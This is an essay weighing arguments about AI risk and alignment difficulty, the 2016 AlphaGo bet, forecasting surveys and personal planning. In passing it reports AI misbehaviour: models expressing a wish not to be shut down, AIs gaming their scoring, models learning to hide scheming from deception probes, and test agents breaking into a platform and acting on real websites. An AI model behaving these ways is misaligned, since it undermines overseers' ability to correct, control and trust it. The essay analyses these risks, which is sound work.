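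*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author's estimate of the chance of doom has fallen over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them. It also questions the idea that people could control a superintelligence only by methods too clever for it to understand. The writer gives the example of being happily married with a child despite understanding how the hormone oxytocin encourages attachment and why evolution favoured it.

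This is an appealing example, but it also supports the pessimists. The writer admits he is only weakly aligned with evolutionary fitness, since he considered becoming a sperm donor but never got round to it. Evolution produced someone who loves his family, which is close to what it selected for, but who doesn't try to have as many descendants as possible. An AI with aims similarly close to those of its makers might be harmless, or it might be like the cake-maker that prefers crystals.

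Eden expects superhuman AI to arrive before alignment is ready. He compares alignment with making steam engines safe, which engineers did largely by learning from boilers that exploded. That took about 200 years and 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work, so learning was slow even when people survived the mistakes. Alignment has had 25 years and 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, and Eden guesses that the work is 10–20% done. The estimates came largely from asking chatbots, so they are very rough.

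### What researchers have learned by practising

The early practice gave mixed results. In 2023, ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, but clever users could easily get it to break them. Zvi reported that almost any request to write in an unusual style would work, and that OpenAI could patch individual tricks but not the general weakness. He also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some worrying behaviours, such as expressing a wish not to be shut down, increased with model size and with more training on human ratings.

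Alexander's 2026 assessment is more hopeful, but he notes that many AIs still cheat or exploit flaws in how developers score them. Pessimists also argue that training covers only a small fraction of the ways an AI might behave. If training in one area does shift behaviour in others, practice on today's models is very useful. But Eden's case depends on the lessons carrying over to much stronger models, and good behaviour from a chatbot is only weak evidence that they will.

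It may also become harder to tell whether the training has worked. In the future that Alexander thinks is most likely, AI systems as good as the top human researchers start working on alignment in the early 2030s. They help people build good probes, which examine a model's inner workings for signs of deception. Developers then train models against the probes, which sometimes works but sometimes teaches a model to hide its scheming where the probes can't detect it.

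Alexander expects the probes to succeed in the end, with help from other techniques and some luck, though he says that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic. If the probes fail, a deceptive model will produce the same reassuring results as an honest one, and researchers will have no visible mistake to learn from.

People still have to act on a mistake once it is obvious. Yudkowsky drew a gloomy lesson from COVID, observing in 2021 that rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Alexander took some comfort from the pandemic because he thought it showed that people never react appropriately but can switch very quickly from doing too little to doing too much. In 2026 he gave a 50% chance that, before people lose the ability to stop AI, there will be a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster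 that frightens people as much as COVID did in March 2020. He was unsure partly because companies could dismiss smaller failures as ordinary bugs.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the kind of damaging but survivable mistake that Eden had in mind. OpenAI itself used the words "warning shot" rather than dismissing it as a bug. In November the company announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its work from within. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended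 actions on real websites. Both companies released stronger models in November.

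## Was the alarm a social effect, and should people act on it?

Eden also doubted the people making the predictions. In the thread, he recalls a bet on the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade. Eden says he bet on AlphaGo and Yudkowsky bet against it, and that Yudkowsky thought a split result was the least likely outcome. AlphaGo won four games to one.

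### What the AlphaGo bet showed

Yudkowsky did lose money on the match. In January 2017, commenting on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), he wrote that he had made and lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump. He didn't say who had taken the other side.

The claim about the split result should be narrower. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) quoted his tweet from the first game, which said the biggest surprise would be for either player "to win by three games instead of four or five". Nobody can win a five-game match by a margin of four, so he must have meant the number of games won, and the score he thought least likely was 3–2, not 4–1.

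AlphaGo's 4–1 win was still awkward for him. He had written the essay after game two and posted it while AlphaGo was winning game three. He argued that Lee was probably far outclassed and that the games looked close only because AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin. He thought AIs spend very little time near human level, and joked that this period in Go had been "a week in late January".

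Lee then won game four. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running account of the match, reported that commentators credited the win to a brilliant 78th move by Lee, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated it. He now thought that machines might remain partly superhuman, with flaws people can still exploit, for longer than he had assumed.

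We can calculate how much that one game should count. If AlphaGo had the same probability *p* of winning each game, the chance of a 4–1 result was 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*), because Lee's single win could have come in any of the five games.

| AlphaGo's chance of winning each game | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 31% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% | 20% |
| 90% | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| 99% | 95% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

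The actual score was more than eight times as likely if AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning each game as if it had a 99% chance. This is fairly good evidence that AlphaGo was not yet almost unbeatable, but five games are too few to distinguish 80% from 90%. The calculation also assumes that the chance was the same in every game, but one commentator thought Lee had learned to read AlphaGo better by game four.

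People did not stay competitive for long. In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. That October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano put the best successor about eight "stones" above the 2016 program, with each stone worth 230 Elo points. With a gap of 1,840 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 40,000. Christiano warned that ratings from programs playing themselves exaggerate such gaps.

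The best program went from beatable to practically unbeatable in about fourteen months. That is much longer than a week, which supports Eden's view that people would get to see powerful but flawed systems, but it is still a short time in which to learn from them. How quickly AIs cross the human range depends heavily on where one starts counting. Yudkowsky predicted that they would cross it faster and faster, as he thought they had in Go compared with chess. Christiano replied that going from strong amateur to best in the world had taken decades in both games.

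The bet is also a poor argument for expecting slow progress, because Yudkowsky lost it by underestimating AI. In 2021 he recalled that "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning and that he hadn't disagreed. As the match approached, he grew nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it. A commenter objected that two public forecasting sites had put AlphaGo's chance at about 65% just before the match. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could take part on those sites, whereas he was recalling what superforecasters had said. In his 2017 comment he also said he had bet alongside superforecasters, but he gave no percentage.

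Whichever figure is right, Yudkowsky was too sceptical about what AI could do. Hassabis wrote that the victory came a decade earlier than many had predicted. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky less because of the bet should also be less confident that AI will take as long to develop as informed people expect. By February 2023, Eden expected slower progress than Yudkowsky did.

### Contagion and incentives

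Eden suspected that the belief in imminent AGI had spread by social contagion, starting with DeepMind's publicity. He argued that AI companies and safety organisations both gain from alarm, and that people who disagree suffer socially. The engineers he had asked did not expect AGI soon.

Some people more worried than Eden share parts of this suspicion. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky gave too much weight to the fact that "DeepMind marketing can find an expert who makes a really bad forecast". Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), published the day after Eden's thread. He recalled an earlier episode in which people had acted on confident predictions that made little physical sense. He blamed a local "social information cascade", in which people adopt a belief because those around them hold it, and told readers to consider whether it was happening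 again.

As Eden largely concedes, a belief that spreads socially can still be true, but the consensus behind it is weaker evidence. If ten people reach a conclusion separately, their agreement is strong evidence, but if one of them persuaded the other nine, it is worth little more than the first person's opinion. The same applies to calm, since engineers who work together can also talk one another out of a worry.

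It is also hard to tell whether people were copying one another's alarm or learning from events. Many took AI more seriously after AlphaGo's victory, which could have been because others did or because each of them noticed a program doing something they had thought was ten years away.

Companies' incentives are just as ambiguous. A company may want investors to think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it has good reason not to tell regulators and customers that the product might kill them. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives soften their language in the press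 to sound sensible.

Coxon gave up his job, which is decent evidence that he was sincere, though it does not make him right. Other researchers then spoke up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who had defended slow takeoff for years, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

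Eden could fairly point out that one dramatic post followed by a run of similar statements is what contagion looks like. But the same thing would happen if researchers had already been worried and had kept quiet until someone else spoke first. In that case, the social pressure Eden described was hiding alarm rather than causing it.

### What larger samples show

Eden chose his small group of engineers himself, so surveys are a better guide to what informed people expected. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a 2022 forecasting tournament. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large panel's answers, from April and May 2026. The table adds a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of a conference on existential risk.

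| Who answered | What they were forecasting | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Existential-risk conference, February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
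| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

Eden's expectation of several decades was therefore quite ordinary in 2023, and it is still close to the expert panel's view. But the panel used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Combined with the median date of 2050, this implies roughly a 40% chance by then.

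The surveys have problems too. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the researchers' median dates for the two milestones are 69 years apart. Their forecasts also change quickly, and the 2047 figure was thirteen years earlier than the one in a similar survey a year before.

Forecasters have recently been raising their expectations of AI. In mid-2025, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected AI by 2040 to be a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards. Nine months later, their most common answer was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. The panel's median expert also predicted that the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 would be ones that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model reached 3 hours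 and 6 minutes, about twice the record when the survey opened.

Estimates of danger depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. The researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience's median before the event was around 50%, but the audience had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question more than two years later. The 59 people at the existential-risk conference gave a median of 25% for such an outcome before 2100.

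Eden would predict this pattern, with the most alarm among people who spend time in communities where alarm is common. But people who find the argument convincing are also more likely to join those communities, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects. Concern also extends beyond safety groups. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

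### How to live with the uncertainty

Eden advised most people to think less about AI, keep saving and have children if they want them. Zvi gave much the same practical advice, even though he thought AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if it came reasonably soon.

Zvi's reasoning was mostly about timing. Even someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2050 and kill everyone could be alive and unable to pay when a large loan comes due in 2033. He therefore advised against large debts, except for a mortgage. He recommended saving for retirement because money would be useful in many possible futures, and because an American who needs it early can usually withdraw it for a 10% penalty plus tax. He also warned that people who live only for pleasure soon find it empty, and that those who burn themselves out are unable to help.

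On having children, Eden wrote that he would much rather exist for a while than never exist at all. Some readers disagreed. One didn't want to have children who would die early. Another, aged 34, had begun saving less and thought having biological children was less likely. Better forecasts would not fully resolve this dispute, because people who agree about the odds can still disagree about whether a short life is worth starting.

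Eden and Zvi differ most on how much people should think about the subject. Zvi told anyone who was losing sleep over AI, or making major decisions because of it, to study the arguments and form their own view. Eden's advice is easier to take and probably better for most people's peace of mind. But if everyone followed it, governments would hear about AI mainly from the companies building it and the people most frightened of it.

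People can also take AI seriously in one part of life and ignore it in another. *Personal AI Planning* is by someone who expects serious changes within two to five years and plans for them at work, which involves detecting dangerous pathogens. At home, the same person saves for retirement, books dance performances a year ahead and is raising children for something like the world of the recent past. The writer admits that, seen one way, this makes no sense. It is easier to justify if, as Zvi argued, people lose little by having made ordinary plans when the world ends, but would badly miss those plans when it doesn't.

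Eden also told people to write their predictions down and check them later. The AlphaGo bet shows why, since five years afterwards people were still arguing about whether forecasters had said 20% or 65%.

A written bet can also mislead people about what the bettor believes. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. In the 2021 conversation Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, cited the bet as a sign of strong views about timing. She also said Yudkowsky had forecast a more than two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, which a later note corrected. When the bet was made, Yudkowsky had said that it was not necessarily a strong statement of belief, and that he was jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below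 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

Christiano wanted predictions that people could check well before any catastrophe. He offered to bet on robotics, wages, the economic value of language models, or how long AI would take to improve from the level of an average high-school student in mathematics to winning a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think he knew numbers. Eden also gave few numbers, but people can check his forecast of an AI winter.
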